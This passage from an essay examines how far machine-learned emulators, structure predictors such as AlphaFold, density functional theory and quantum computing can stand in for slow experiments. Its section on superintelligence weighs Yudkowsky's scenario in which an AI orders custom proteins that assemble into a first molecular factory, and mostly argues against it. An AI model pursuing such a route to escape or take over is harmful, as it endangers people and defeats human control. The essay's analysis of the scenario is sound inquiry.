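where $k_BT$ is about 0.6 kcal/mol at room temperature. An error of 1 kcal/mol therefore makes the ratio wrong by a factor of about five. A shape that the protein adopts 10% of the time might come out at 2%, or at 37%. Lewis and colleagues note that two different force fields can disagree by about as much. Such a model can reveal that a shape exists, but it is a poor guide to exactly how common the shape is.

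Drug designers look for cryptic pockets, hollows in a protein that appear only in some of its shapes and can hold a drug. In 34 known cases, BioEmu found the shape that holds a small molecule 86% of the time, but the empty shape 56% of the time. Lewis and colleagues suspect the gap comes from a bias in the structure databases, which often contain many structures of a protein with something bound to it and only one or a few without.

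The gain in speed also needs some bookkeeping. Olsson, Noé and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Under the Streetlight*, complain that papers on such models often leave out the cost of the training simulations. For a model of one molecule, the number of questions it must answer to pay for itself is

$$N = \frac{\text{cost of training data} + \text{cost of training}}{\text{saving per question}}$$

BioEmu covers many proteins, so the computing it required is spread much more widely, but only to the extent that it works on proteins unlike those in its training set. Olsson and colleagues also object that most papers compare their models with plain molecular dynamics, when chemists would otherwise use enhanced sampling. Their criticism comes from inside the field, since one of them, Frank Noé, led the work on BioEmu.

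### BioEmu2: jumping ahead in time

BioEmu gives no information about how long anything takes. Its successor does, and it also handles DNA, RNA, drug-like molecules and complexes of several proteins. Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *BioEmu2*, published in November, train it on pairs of snapshots from the same MD run, separated by a known time lag τ. The network receives the first snapshot, the lag and a noisy copy of the second snapshot, and learns to remove the noise. After training, it needs only a starting structure, a lag and pure noise, and it generates a structure that the molecule might have reached by then:

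$$x_{t+\tau} \sim p_\tau(\,\cdot \mid x_t)$$

Different noise gives a different outcome, which is realistic because collisions with water can send the same structure along many paths. Feeding each result back in as the next starting point produces a long trajectory.

A jump takes the same amount of computation whatever its length. One jump of 5 microseconds replaces 2.5 billion steps of 2 femtoseconds each. For jumps much longer than a millisecond, the starting structure has no influence, and the model draws a typical shape, as BioEmu does. The designers chose that limit, so it isn't evidence of how long a real protein's starting structure affects its later shape.

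Gastegger and colleagues first tested how accurately BioEmu2 predicts the share of a protein's population in each shape. For the shapes it produced, its free-energy errors against MD were between 0.7 and 1.2 kcal/mol, so a shape's share was typically off by a factor of three to seven. But for single proteins and protein complexes, it produced only about half of the states that MD reached, and the error figure doesn't count the missing ones. These states are very fine subdivisions, though, and the model found all the main shapes in the examples that the paper illustrates. The original BioEmu is still better on single proteins, probably because BioEmu2 has not yet had the final training stage on measured stabilities.

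BioEmu2's timing was also checked in 78 systems by measuring how much of the starting shape was still detectable after 100 nanoseconds. In most systems, BioEmu2 differed from molecular dynamics (MD) by no more than two random halves of the MD data differed from each other. Where the gap was larger, the motion BioEmu2 simulated was usually too fast. A hundred one-nanosecond jumps gave about the same result as a single 100-nanosecond jump, so errors did not noticeably build up.

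The most ambitious test went far beyond 100 nanoseconds and involved MCL-1, a protein that protects cells from self-destruction, and a piece of PUMA, a protein that counteracts it. This piece is floppy on its own and folds into a helix as it settles into a groove on MCL-1. Gastegger and colleagues ran BioEmu2 500 times from one structure with PUMA outside the groove. Each run covered 6.5 milliseconds, in jumps that lengthened from one nanosecond to 5 microseconds. The runs totaled more than three seconds of simulated motion, which would take Anton 3 nearly 90 years at its speed for a million atoms.

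PUMA bound correctly in 262 runs within the first millisecond and in 391 (78%) by the end. About three quarters of the successful runs first passed through a state with a misplaced helix. In one of them, PUMA stayed two turns out of position for more than half a millisecond, then moved into place within a single jump.

If binding were a single random event with a constant rate, 262 successes in the first millisecond would lead to about 496 by the end, over 100 more than the actual count. PUMA could often be getting trapped in a wrong position, which would be worth knowing about the real protein. The model could also have a fault that appears only over long times or long jumps.

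The training data can't settle this, because nearly all the MD data from which BioEmu2 learned timing comes from runs of up to one microsecond, and about half of the PUMA runs took more than 900 microseconds to bind. Gastegger and colleagues say that rates and pathways for slow processes such as binding and folding are not yet quantitatively established. They call such predictions "qualitative hypotheses" until someone validates them against experiments.

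### Errors the emulator inherits

An emulator trained on MD also learns the force field's mistakes. If the force field makes a certain helix too stable, the emulator will too, and drawing more structures from it won't reveal the error. Gastegger and colleagues use biasing with BioEmu2 to reach rare shapes, but they point out that reweighting recovers only the model's own statistics and doesn't correct its errors.

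Sampling errors can be partly corrected. Viguera Diez and colleagues trained a similar jumping model on short MD runs of many small molecules. For one molecule that was not in the training data, an ordinary run of 36.5 nanoseconds missed the most stable shape. The model found it and estimated the switching time to the right order of magnitude, as a 16-millisecond MD run confirmed. A model trained only on a short run of that molecule missed the shape, so the first model's success must have come from training on the other molecules. This is evidence that a learned predictor can predict behavior beyond what any single run in its training data covers. However, the molecules were very small, and on chains twice as long as those in training, the model's energies drifted and long runs became unstable.

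Laboratory data can also correct the force field's mistakes, but only for properties that someone has measured. BioEmu's final training stage makes this correction for the stability of small proteins.

Outside tests of BioEmu have been small and mostly unfavourable:

- *Static Recovery Is Not Dynamic Stability* (2026) compared it with reference simulations of ten artificial proteins. The overlap in key contacts between atoms averaged 0.49, against 0.64 for fresh MD runs. The reference was itself MD, which gave MD an advantage.
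- *GeoGraph* (2025) reports a trial on 100 proteins without a fixed shape. On all five measures of size and shape, BioEmu did worse than guessing the average every time. Lewis and colleagues had found that its predicted sizes for such proteins correlated well with experiments.
- *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) warns that a wrong starting structure can carry through to the whole set of predicted shapes, and cites the protein pro-IL-18 as a case.

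A larger test faces a difficulty central to Olsson and colleagues' paper. Chemists want emulators for exactly those proteins that MD can't simulate for long enough, so there is no complete simulation to compare with. A short simulation can be worse than none, because if it never reached a rare shape, a model that correctly predicts that shape will appear to be wrong. A model can also match the population of every shape and still get every rate wrong, since populations don't depend on how fast the molecule switches between shapes. For rates, Olsson and colleagues recommend experiments that track the switching, such as attaching fluorescent dyes to a protein and recording how the light from single molecules flickers as they change shape.

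## Predicting protein structures without simulating folding

Proteins typically take between a few microseconds and a few minutes to fold, and a molecular dynamics (MD) simulation would need years to cover one second of folding. AlphaFold 2, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts the folded shape from the amino acid sequence in minutes because it does not simulate the folding.

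### Contacts inferred from evolution

AlphaFold's main clue comes from evolution. Many species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. Suppose two amino acids are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein, where the positive charge of one attracts the negative charge of the other. A mutation that makes the positive one negative pushes them apart and damages the protein. A second mutation that makes the originally negative one positive repairs the damage, so organisms with both changes do well. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, and a pair that changes together probably touches.

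A simple statistic measures this tendency. Let $f_i(a)$ be the share of related sequences with amino acid a at position i, and $f_{ij}(a,b)$ the share that have a at position i and b at position j. The mutual information between the two positions is

$$M_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_{ij}(a,b)\,\ln\frac{f_{ij}(a,b)}{f_i(a)\,f_j(b)}$$

If the two positions vary independently, M is zero. Suppose instead that each position has the same positive amino acid in half the species and the same negative one in the other half, and that the two positions always have opposite charges. Each of the two possible combinations then occurs in 50% of species, rather than the 25% expected by chance, and M is ln 2, or about 0.69.

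This statistic also produces false positives. If amino acid A touches B and B touches C, A and C may change together without touching. Closely related species also share amino acids simply because they have a common ancestor. Biologists spent years devising formulas to filter out such signals. DeepMind instead trained a neural network on proteins whose structures laboratories had already determined, so the network learned which sequence patterns go with which shapes.

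AlphaFold 2 works with two tables, one of related sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. It also processes the pairs in groups of three, because the distances between any three amino acids must be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs, but 294 numbers are enough to fix the relative positions of 100 points, so a consistent set of distances largely determines the shape. The last part of the network converts the pair table into coordinates. The program then feeds its answer back into the network a few times to refine it, but these rounds don't correspond to stages of folding.

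### The waiting saved and the waiting already done

The main test of such programs is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are about to determine. Entrants predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. This is strict validation because nobody can fit a model to a structure that isn't public yet.

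The average accuracy in CASP was around 20% for decades, according to PDB-101's *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB*. In the 14th round in 2020, AlphaFold 2 consistently matched the accuracy of the lower-resolution laboratory methods.

Moran (2026) recounts in *For decades, working out the shape of a single protein* that finding one structure in the laboratory could take years. AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins. If the laboratory work takes a year and the prediction ten minutes, the prediction is about 50,000 times faster.

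But that figure compares AlphaFold with laboratory work rather than with folding itself. For a protein that folds in one second, ten minutes of computing gives a speed ratio R of 1/600, so AlphaFold is slower than the process whose result it predicts. The long wait came from measurement, because researchers had to make enough pure protein, crystallize it or freeze it for an electron microscope, and work out the atoms' positions from the data. AlphaFold is therefore weak evidence against Kelly's point that nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. It does show that an experiment may take a long time for reasons that have little to do with the speed of the natural process, and that computation can then save nearly all of the wait.

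Researchers who determined protein structures experimentally had already done much of the waiting. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, dates from 1971. It held more than 150,000 structures when developers trained AlphaFold and similar programs, and PDB-101, the archive's educational site, credits this collection with making the programs possible. The 200 million predictions amount to about 1,300 for each of those structures. That is a large gain, even though nobody would have spent years in the laboratory on most of the predicted proteins.

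In December, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI coding agents could predict protein structures within fixed time limits. The agents did reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. A far more capable system might still be able to work from physics alone, but so far stored observations matter a great deal.

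### After 2020

The CASP organisers' page for the *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes a second jump in accuracy in 2022, for complexes of several proteins, and then signs of a plateau in 2024. By then, many predictions for single proteins were highly accurate, and the programs' estimates of their own accuracy were consistently reliable. Reliable estimates matter almost as much as accurate predictions because they help biologists decide which structures they still need to determine in the laboratory.

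The remaining weaknesses mostly follow from the method. Proteins with few known relatives, such as many from viruses, offer little evolutionary evidence. How an antibody binds its target is also hard to predict, because the body makes new antibodies within weeks and the two have not evolved together long enough to accumulate matching changes. In the 2024 round, deep learning usually predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known. The organisers designed the 2026 round around these weaknesses.

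The results of that round came out in Rome at the end of November. The news agency Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes such as antibodies bound to their targets. Their system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs and selects among their predictions. Rankings only compare entrants, so these first places don't show whether accuracy has risen above the 2024 plateau.

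AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Several open models now do the same, and one of them, BioEmu2, also predicts motion. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that designs drugs, presented IsoDDE, a successor to AlphaFold 3. On 334 unfamiliar antibody-target pairs, IsoDDE produced high-quality structures 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3.

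### Familiar and unfamiliar drugs

Chemists designing a drug want to know a ligand's pose, meaning where and how the small molecule sits in a protein. AlphaFold 3 at first seemed to have nearly solved this problem. On the standard PoseBusters test, it placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of the right position without being told the binding site, compared with 38% for the best earlier result (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*). When given the site, it reached 93%, compared with about 60% for a conventional physics-based program.

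However, 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters closely resemble ones in the training data, as Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. They built a harder benchmark, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 complexes released after the training data ended in September 2021. For each complex, they looked for the most similar one in the training data, counting it as similar only if a similar ligand was bound in a similar way in a similar pocket. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three models of the same type.

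All four did well on familiar complexes and much worse on unfamiliar ones. AlphaFold 3 modelled the pocket well in 92% of cases, so the protein structure was rarely the problem. A conventional docking program, given the protein's true shape, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the physics of the unfamiliar ones is no harder. Škrinjar and colleagues also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training example. On familiar complexes this came quite close to AlphaFold 3, although they used the true answer to pick the example.

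They conclude that the models largely memorise poses. More data of the same kind didn't fix this. Boltz-2 was trained on 20 further months of structures (over 25,000 entries), so more of the test cases were familiar, but it did no better than its predecessor on the unfamiliar ones. The exceptions were molecules such as common enzyme cofactors, which appear in the archive bound to many different proteins. A new drug candidate usually has no such record, so the models are less useful to chemists when a candidate is more original.

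Two later results soften this conclusion. IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses. AlphaFold 3 must therefore have failed on more than half of them, but the failure wasn't a limit of learned prediction in general. In *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, AlphaFold 3 put 94% of ligands in the right part of the pocket, compared with 83% for a conventional docking program. It often got the exact pose right even for ligands unlike those in its training data. All 557 ligands bind the same protein, though, so the study doesn't test new pockets.

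A prediction can also be useful without being exact. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, a later version of the same study, cites earlier work in which chemists searched for new ligands using AlphaFold 2 structures and, separately, laboratory structures. The two searches found about the same number of ligands, of similar quality. The chemists still had to test the candidates, but they could have started the search without waiting for the laboratory structures.

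### Destroying the binding site

Masters and colleagues asked whether the models' correct answers come from the forces between atoms or from resemblance to known cases. They took CDK2, a protein that helps control cell division, with its natural partner ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. On the computer they replaced every amino acid that touches ATP, in three different ways:

- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that held ATP in place;
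- with phenylalanine, a bulky one, which should fill the pocket and force ATP out;
- with amino acids of contrasting size and chemistry.

After the first change, all four models they tested still placed ATP in its original position. After the second, two of them still placed it entirely inside the blocked pocket, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The training data included CDK2 with ATP, but three of the models gave similar results on a complex that wasn't in the training data.

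They then repeated the changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Where its confidence score was above 80 out of 100, it placed 78% of the ligands correctly in the intact proteins. After the changes, it still put 42% to 52% in the original position. A high confidence score therefore did little to rule out this error, whereas the confidence estimates for single proteins were reliable.

The glycine test is the least convincing of the three. The models have to put the ligand somewhere because they can't output that it doesn't bind, and an emptied pocket may still be the best place for it. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, and some might not fold. The overlapping atoms are harder to explain away. But the models did respond to some chemical changes. When Masters and colleagues altered a sugar step by step so that it could no longer bind well, Chai-1 moved it out of its pocket after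 the first step, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually.

This is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to skip experiments. Drug resistance, for example, often starts with a mutation in the binding site, and a model that does not account for such mutations would predict that the drug still works.

### What one observation can add

A small experiment can sometimes rescue a failed prediction. Gastegger and colleagues ran BioEmu2 on 8WY8, a complex of several protein chains with a total of 4,020 amino acids. The predicted positions had a root-mean-square error of 71.2 Å, so the overall arrangement was badly wrong. When they gave the model one contact, between a particular amino acid in one chain and its counterpart in another, the error fell to 5.0 Å. A score for how well the chains fit together, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.10 to 0.46. By the usual standards, 0.46 is acceptable but well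 below the 0.8 required for high quality.

There are about eight million possible pairs among 4,020 amino acids, so specifying one takes only about 23 bits of information. So little information can help this much only because the model already contains a great deal. It had probably predicted the shapes of the separate chains fairly well, and the one contact ruled out most of the wrong ways to put them together.

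A laboratory can often find such a contact by adding a chemical that links neighbouring amino acids, which is usually much less work than determining the whole structure. This supports the weak claim. But it is a single example, on a complex whose structure was already known, and it doesn't show how often one contact is enough or how a researcher would know which one to look for. BioEmu2 also predicted another complex of about the same size, 9Q3J, to within 2.0 Å without a hint.

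### What AlphaFold proves about superintelligence

Yudkowsky uses AlphaFold to defend a version of the courier scenario in which the delivered proteins form a first tiny factory. In *A List of Lethalities* (2022), he recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers, and says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2.

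He is right about that objection. The critics assumed that finding a protein's folded shape required simulating the folding or searching through all possible shapes. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take three positions, there would be about $5\times10^{47}$ shapes to search. AlphaFold predicted structures without doing either. So the amount of computation needed to simulate a process is a poor guide to whether someone can predict its outcome, and a biological question isn't necessarily out of reach because a full simulation would be impractical.

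The success doesn't show that every process has such a shortcut, or that intelligence alone can find one. Predicting protein structures this way needed the Protein Data Bank and billions of sequences from living things, which record what evolution produced over a very long time. A molecular machine unlike anything in nature has no evolutionary relatives whose sequences could be compared with its own.

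Critics add that predicting a folded shape isn't enough to design a working device. The parts of a tiny factory would have to come together in water, bind in the right order, move in the right way and respond to signals. A response to an electrical signal, for instance, depends on the behaviour of electrons, which AlphaFold doesn't predict. The chance of an error also grows with the number of parts. If a device has ten parts and each prediction has an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten are right only 35% of the time. If an AI ordered ten different designs and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one worked would rise to nearly 99%. But designs from the same model may share the same mistake, and someone would still have to test them.

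In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call such engineering "mostly like a cognitive challenge" but still expect it to need a fairly short testing phase. They also concede that a first idea for a very new and complex design is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere," whereas the first design in the courier story is flawless.

Their expectation of short tests is partly reasonable, because molecules can act quickly. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo through cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, so a laboratory that has made a new version could see almost immediately whether it walks. Most of the delay would come from making and measuring the proteins, and better methods can shorten both. This doesn't justify expecting short tests of a drug that may harm the liver after months of use, because the harm takes that long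 to develop in the body.

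## Computing chemical reactions and material properties

Chemical reactions make and break bonds, and bonds depend on electrons, which ordinary molecular dynamics doesn't track. Physicists have had the equation that governs electrons, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926, so chemistry satisfies the first of the five requirements, known rules, almost perfectly. But as the number of electrons grows, solving the equation exactly soon takes more computing power than anyone could build.

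### The many-electron problem

To describe one electron, a computer can divide space into a grid and store one number for each point. With 10 points in each direction, that makes 1,000 numbers. But electrons repel each other, so where one is likely to be depends on where the others are. Two electrons need a number for every pair of positions, which makes a million. With K points in each direction, N electrons need

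$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Even on this coarse grid they need $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists reduce the count by allowing each electron only a limited set of orbitals (patterns in space that an electron can occupy) and listing every way to distribute the electrons among them. The list still grows exponentially. In *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025) solved the equation for a magnesium atom, whose 12 electrons could be arranged among 100 possible places in $1.05\times10^{15}$ ways. The calculation took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. For propane, *Go Green* (2024) cites an exact calculation that took 113.6 hours on 256 nodes, although it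 used a very crude set of orbitals.

At about this size, adding two electrons and two orbitals can multiply the number of arrangements by about 15, so a computer a million times as powerful could handle only about ten more electrons. Approximate methods can handle many more, because most arrangements hardly affect the energy and a program can leave them out. It is hard to know which arrangements matter and how much error comes from omitting the rest.

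### Density functional theory

The most widely used approximation is density functional theory (DFT). It replaces the list of arrangements with the electron density, which is the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. On the 10-point grid, describing the salt unit this way takes 1,000 numbers instead of $10^{84}$. The computing time for standard versions of DFT grows as the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule with twice as many electrons takes eight times as long.

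Density functional theory (DFT) is exact in principle, but one term in its energy formula is unknown. This term, the exchange-correlation functional, accounts for the quantum effects that make electrons avoid one another. Chemists have devised hundreds of approximations to it and often choose the one that worked best on similar molecules, so even a calculation from basic physics can depend on earlier experiments.

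Computational physicists have used the band gap to argue that knowing the laws of physics doesn't give a superintelligence the answers. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, and it determines, for example, the colour of an LED. Suppose someone wants the band gap of an unfamiliar crystal to within 1%. The simplest version of DFT, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform cloud. A more accurate method called GW takes more of their interactions into account, but its cost grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If a 128-core computer needs one minute for 100 electrons with LDA, the times are roughly as follows:

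| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These figures are only illustrative because they ignore differences in how efficiently the two methods run. Neither method reaches the target, however long it runs. LDA often gives half the true gap or less, and the best GW results in the example were off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

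One reply is that a superintelligence would find a better approximation. Sceptics answer that nobody can be sure a fast and accurate one exists. That is a reasonable objection to such a strong claim, but the scaling figures describe two particular methods and don't show that every method must be slow. The sceptics also made their argument before the newest methods appeared. They argued that machine learning trained on DFT results can't be more accurate than DFT, though they accepted that researchers might find a better exchange-correlation functional. Researchers have since made progress on both machine learning and functionals.

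### Barriers and reaction times

Reactions are a better test of whether computation can replace waiting, because some take days or years. For a reaction to happen, the molecules have to pass through an arrangement with a higher energy, called the barrier. In a reaction that takes a day, they spend nearly all of that day jostling without getting over it. A chemist therefore doesn't have to simulate the whole day. If the barrier is $\Delta G^\ddagger$, the rate is approximately

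$$k = \frac{k_BT}{h}\,e^{-\Delta G^\ddagger/RT}$$

and half of the starting material has reacted after a time of ln(2)/k. At room temperature, $k_BT/h$ is about $6.2\times10^{12}$ per second and RT is 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol).

This shortcut saves a great deal of computing, but it makes the answer very sensitive to errors in the barrier. Suppose a calculation gives a barrier of 24.4 kcal/mol, which corresponds to a half-life of one day. If the true barrier is 1 kcal/mol lower or higher, the half-life is 4.4 hours or 5.4 days. An error of 3 kcal/mol, about 12% of the barrier, changes the half-life by a factor of more than 150, to nine minutes or five months. Chemists therefore aim for errors below about 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy.

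Chemists can also shorten the wait without computation by heating the mixture. If the barrier stays the same, raising the temperature from 25 to 60 °C makes the one-day reaction about 85 times faster, so half the material reacts in 17 minutes. Heating doesn't always work, because it can start other reactions or destroy a delicate molecule such as an enzyme.

### Learned functionals and force fields

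Microsoft's Skala functional uses a neural network for the unknown term in DFT. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences, almost all from computationally demanding calculations on small molecules rather than from new experiments. Skala's developers could compute their training data because the governing equation is known, whereas AlphaFold's developers needed structures that laboratories had determined over decades.

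On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol. The best conventional functional in the comparison has an error of 3.2 and takes more compute to run. The results for barriers are mixed. On one set of 76 barriers, Skala's average error is 1.75 kcal/mol, compared with 5.1 for the popular functional B3LYP and 1.2 for the best competitor. On a smaller set of diverse reactions, Skala is the most accurate, with an error of 0.53. An error of 1.75 kcal/mol still changes the predicted reaction time by a factor of about 19, and an error of 0.53 changes it by a factor of 2.4.

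Machine-learned force fields save more time because they don't calculate the behavior of the electrons. They are trained on DFT results to predict the energy from the positions of the atoms, and unlike the force fields in ordinary molecular dynamics, they allow bonds to break. Several recent ones were trained on Open Molecules 2025, a large public collection of DFT results. *MACE-POLAR-1* (2026) compares their accuracy on the barriers of small molecules. The best of them, UMA-M, had a weighted error of 1.56 kcal/mol, only slightly above the 1.27 of the DFT method that supplied its training data.

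In *Quantum-accurate atomistic modeling of enzyme catalysis using a machine learned potential*, Gao, Shayesteh Zadeh and colleagues (2026) applied a related force field to whole enzymes in water, with up to 54,000 atoms. They report that it ran about 1,000 times faster than the usual approach, which uses quantum mechanics only for the part of the enzyme where the reaction happens. It still simulated at most a few million steps a day, or a few nanoseconds of motion, so they needed enhanced sampling to get over the energy barriers.

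In one of their test cases, chorismate, a molecule that plants and bacteria use to make amino acids, slowly rearranges itself in water. The measured barrier is 102.6 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), so half the chorismate reacts in about 22 hours at 27 °C, the temperature of the simulation. The computed barrier was 119.8 kJ/mol, and the rate from a separate simulation gives a half-life of about 2.4 years. Gao and colleagues describe the two barriers as in good agreement, and an error of 17% is small for such a large simulation, but the predicted half-life is nearly 1,000 times too long.

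The results for enzymes were uneven:

- An enzyme called chorismate mutase speeds up the same reaction. The computed barrier was about 11 kJ/mol too high, which makes the predicted reaction about 75 times too slow. The predicted speed-up over plain water was about 30 million-fold, compared with a measured 1 to 10 million. This comparison came out better than either rate because much of the error cancelled.
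- For PETase, which breaks down the plastic in drinks bottles, the barrier was 79.0 kJ/mol, against a measured 75.2. The corresponding error in the rate is about fivefold.
- For NDPK, which moves phosphate groups between molecules, the barrier was at least 17 kJ/mol too high.

Part of the error for chorismate mutase comes from the training data. For chorismate without water or enzyme, the DFT method that produced the data gives a barrier about 10 kJ/mol higher than a more accurate calculation does.

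However, models may be able to avoid inheriting such errors. Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods*, trained one model on ammonia energies from several methods, labelling each energy with the method that produced it. Chemists already have formulas that use results from a few such methods to estimate what a better one would give. When the team applied these formulas to the model's predictions, the average error was 0.017 kcal/mol, compared with 0.085 for the best method in the training data.

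For malonaldehyde, in which a hydrogen atom jumps between two oxygen atoms, Dral and colleagues reduced the barrier error from 1.23 to 0.05 kcal/mol. This is less impressive because they had adjusted the model to that same barrier using two computationally demanding calculations. Both molecules are also tiny, with four and nine atoms. Still, the work shows that a learned model can be more accurate than the methods that produced its training data, at least where chemists know from theory how those methods' errors shrink.

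Computed reference data can also contain errors that are hard to notice. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, rechecked published energies for a model of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, and found that one was at least 20 kcal/mol too high. Their own tests showed that this type of calculation can produce wrong answers that pass the usual checks. A model trained on such results would learn the errors.

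### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can represent many electron arrangements at once, so chemistry has long looked like a natural use for it. As of 2026, quantum computers still handle only small parts of large calculations. IBM (2026) reports a simulation of a protein complex with 12,635 atoms, done with the Cleveland Clinic and the Japanese research institute RIKEN. The quantum processors used up to 94 qubits on fragments of the molecule, and ordinary supercomputers combined the results. The quantum part alone took 239 hours, according to *Crossing the 12,000-atom barrier with heterogeneous quantum-classical supercomputing* (2026).

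A team led by Peter Coveney of University College London simulated a protein that cuts itself in two, along with the surrounding membrane and water, a total of 1,173,254 atoms. A quantum processor handled 26 electrons in 26 orbitals. Highfield (2026) explains in *How Science Works* that these electrons have about 100 trillion possible arrangements. That is only a tenth as many as in the exact magnesium calculation, which ran on an ordinary supercomputer. Highfield reports no obvious advantage from using the quantum processor.

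Ordinary computers can now simulate the standard model of FeMoco, the best-known target for quantum computing. FeMoco is the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which allows more than $10^{35}$ arrangements. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, found that the main difficulty was choosing among many fairly simple candidate states. They ranked the candidates with quick calculations and used more demanding ones only on the best.

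The estimate of the lowest energy has an uncertainty of about 1 kcal/mol, but it relies on extrapolation, and the lowest upper limit computed is 8.8 kcal/mol above it. The model also leaves out much of the surrounding protein, and nobody can measure the total energy it gives. Still, the result is good evidence that greater intelligence can help, because a better understanding of the problem made possible a calculation that many had thought would need a new kind of computer.

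Koh and colleagues estimated what a future quantum computer would need for FeMoco and six other systems. By their simpler count, it would need between 1.3 and 6.1 million physical qubits and take between half an hour and nine days. They assumed the quantum computer would cost $7,000 an hour, roughly the current price of a 36-qubit machine, and found that ordinary computers were still cheaper for six of the seven systems. For FeMoco, which was cheaper depended on how they extrapolated the cost of the ordinary calculation. *Scientific applications of quantum computing* (2026) predicts a limited role for quantum computers in biology, such as more accurately modelling the few atoms where a bond breaks, within an otherwise ordinary simulation.

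### Impurities, surfaces and mixing

Even a computer that solved the Schrödinger equation exactly would need the identity and position of each atom as input. Computing the band gap of a block of silicon, for example, requires specifying whether it is crystalline, which impurities it contains, and its temperature and pressure.

A trace impurity can greatly affect how fast a reaction runs. The enzyme chorismate mutase, for example, speeds up the reaction of chorismate at least a millionfold, so one working enzyme molecule for every million chorismate molecules could make the reaction run at least twice as fast as in pure water. An exact calculation for pure water would then give the wrong time for the contaminated solution.

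Surfaces cause similar trouble. Many industrial reactions happen on a solid catalyst, whose surface may have steps, missing atoms or a layer of oxide. *Systematic Fine-Tuning of MACE Interatomic Potentials for Catalysis* (2026) compared several learned force fields on copper. In one reaction, a model predicted a starting position with the molecule turned by more than 40 degrees on the surface. This alone added about 0.2 electronvolts (4.6 kcal/mol) to the model's error in the reaction barrier, enough to change a room-temperature rate more than 2,000-fold. A chemist who doesn't know how molecules sit on a real catalyst could make the same kind of error, even with perfect equations.

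In a large tank, the products of a reaction can also depend on mixing. If the reaction takes a second but stirring takes a minute, the ingredients react wherever they first meet. Some of the product may then react with whatever is in excess there and form unwanted by-products. To predict how much by-product forms, an engineer needs to know the shape of the tank and the speed of the stirrer as well as the energy barriers.

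Engineers can often measure the missing inputs quickly, so getting them doesn't always require a long wait. But someone has to know that these inputs matter, and a superintelligence working only from published data would often have to guess their values.

### Screening

Imperfect calculations are very useful for screening, in which chemists compute a property for many candidates and test only the most promising in the laboratory. A quick, rough calculation might remove 90% of the candidates, and a slower, more accurate one then narrows down the rest. The method only has to put the candidates in roughly the right order, so an error that affects all of them equally does not affect the ranking.

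Suppose 100 out of 10,000 candidate materials would work, and a calculation keeps 90% of the good ones but wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. The laboratory then has 585 candidates to test, 94% fewer than before, but 495 of them (85%) will fail. Luise and colleagues report that, in practice, screening often passes too many candidates and a large share of them fail in the laboratory.

If a second calculation performed equally well and made independent mistakes, 81 good candidates and about 25 bad ones would remain. But two calculations that use the same functional tend to make the same mistakes, so the second helps less.

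The time saved by screening depends on how many materials the laboratory can test at once. If it can test 100 at once and each test takes a week, testing all 10,000 candidates would take nearly two years, while testing the 585 that pass the first calculation would take six weeks. A laboratory that could test all 10,000 at once would finish in a week without any screening. The calculation does not shorten the week that each test takes.

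The final test is still necessary because a calculation covers only the properties that someone thought to compute. A material with the right band gap may fall apart in damp air, or chemists may find no way to make it.

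## Simulating a living cell

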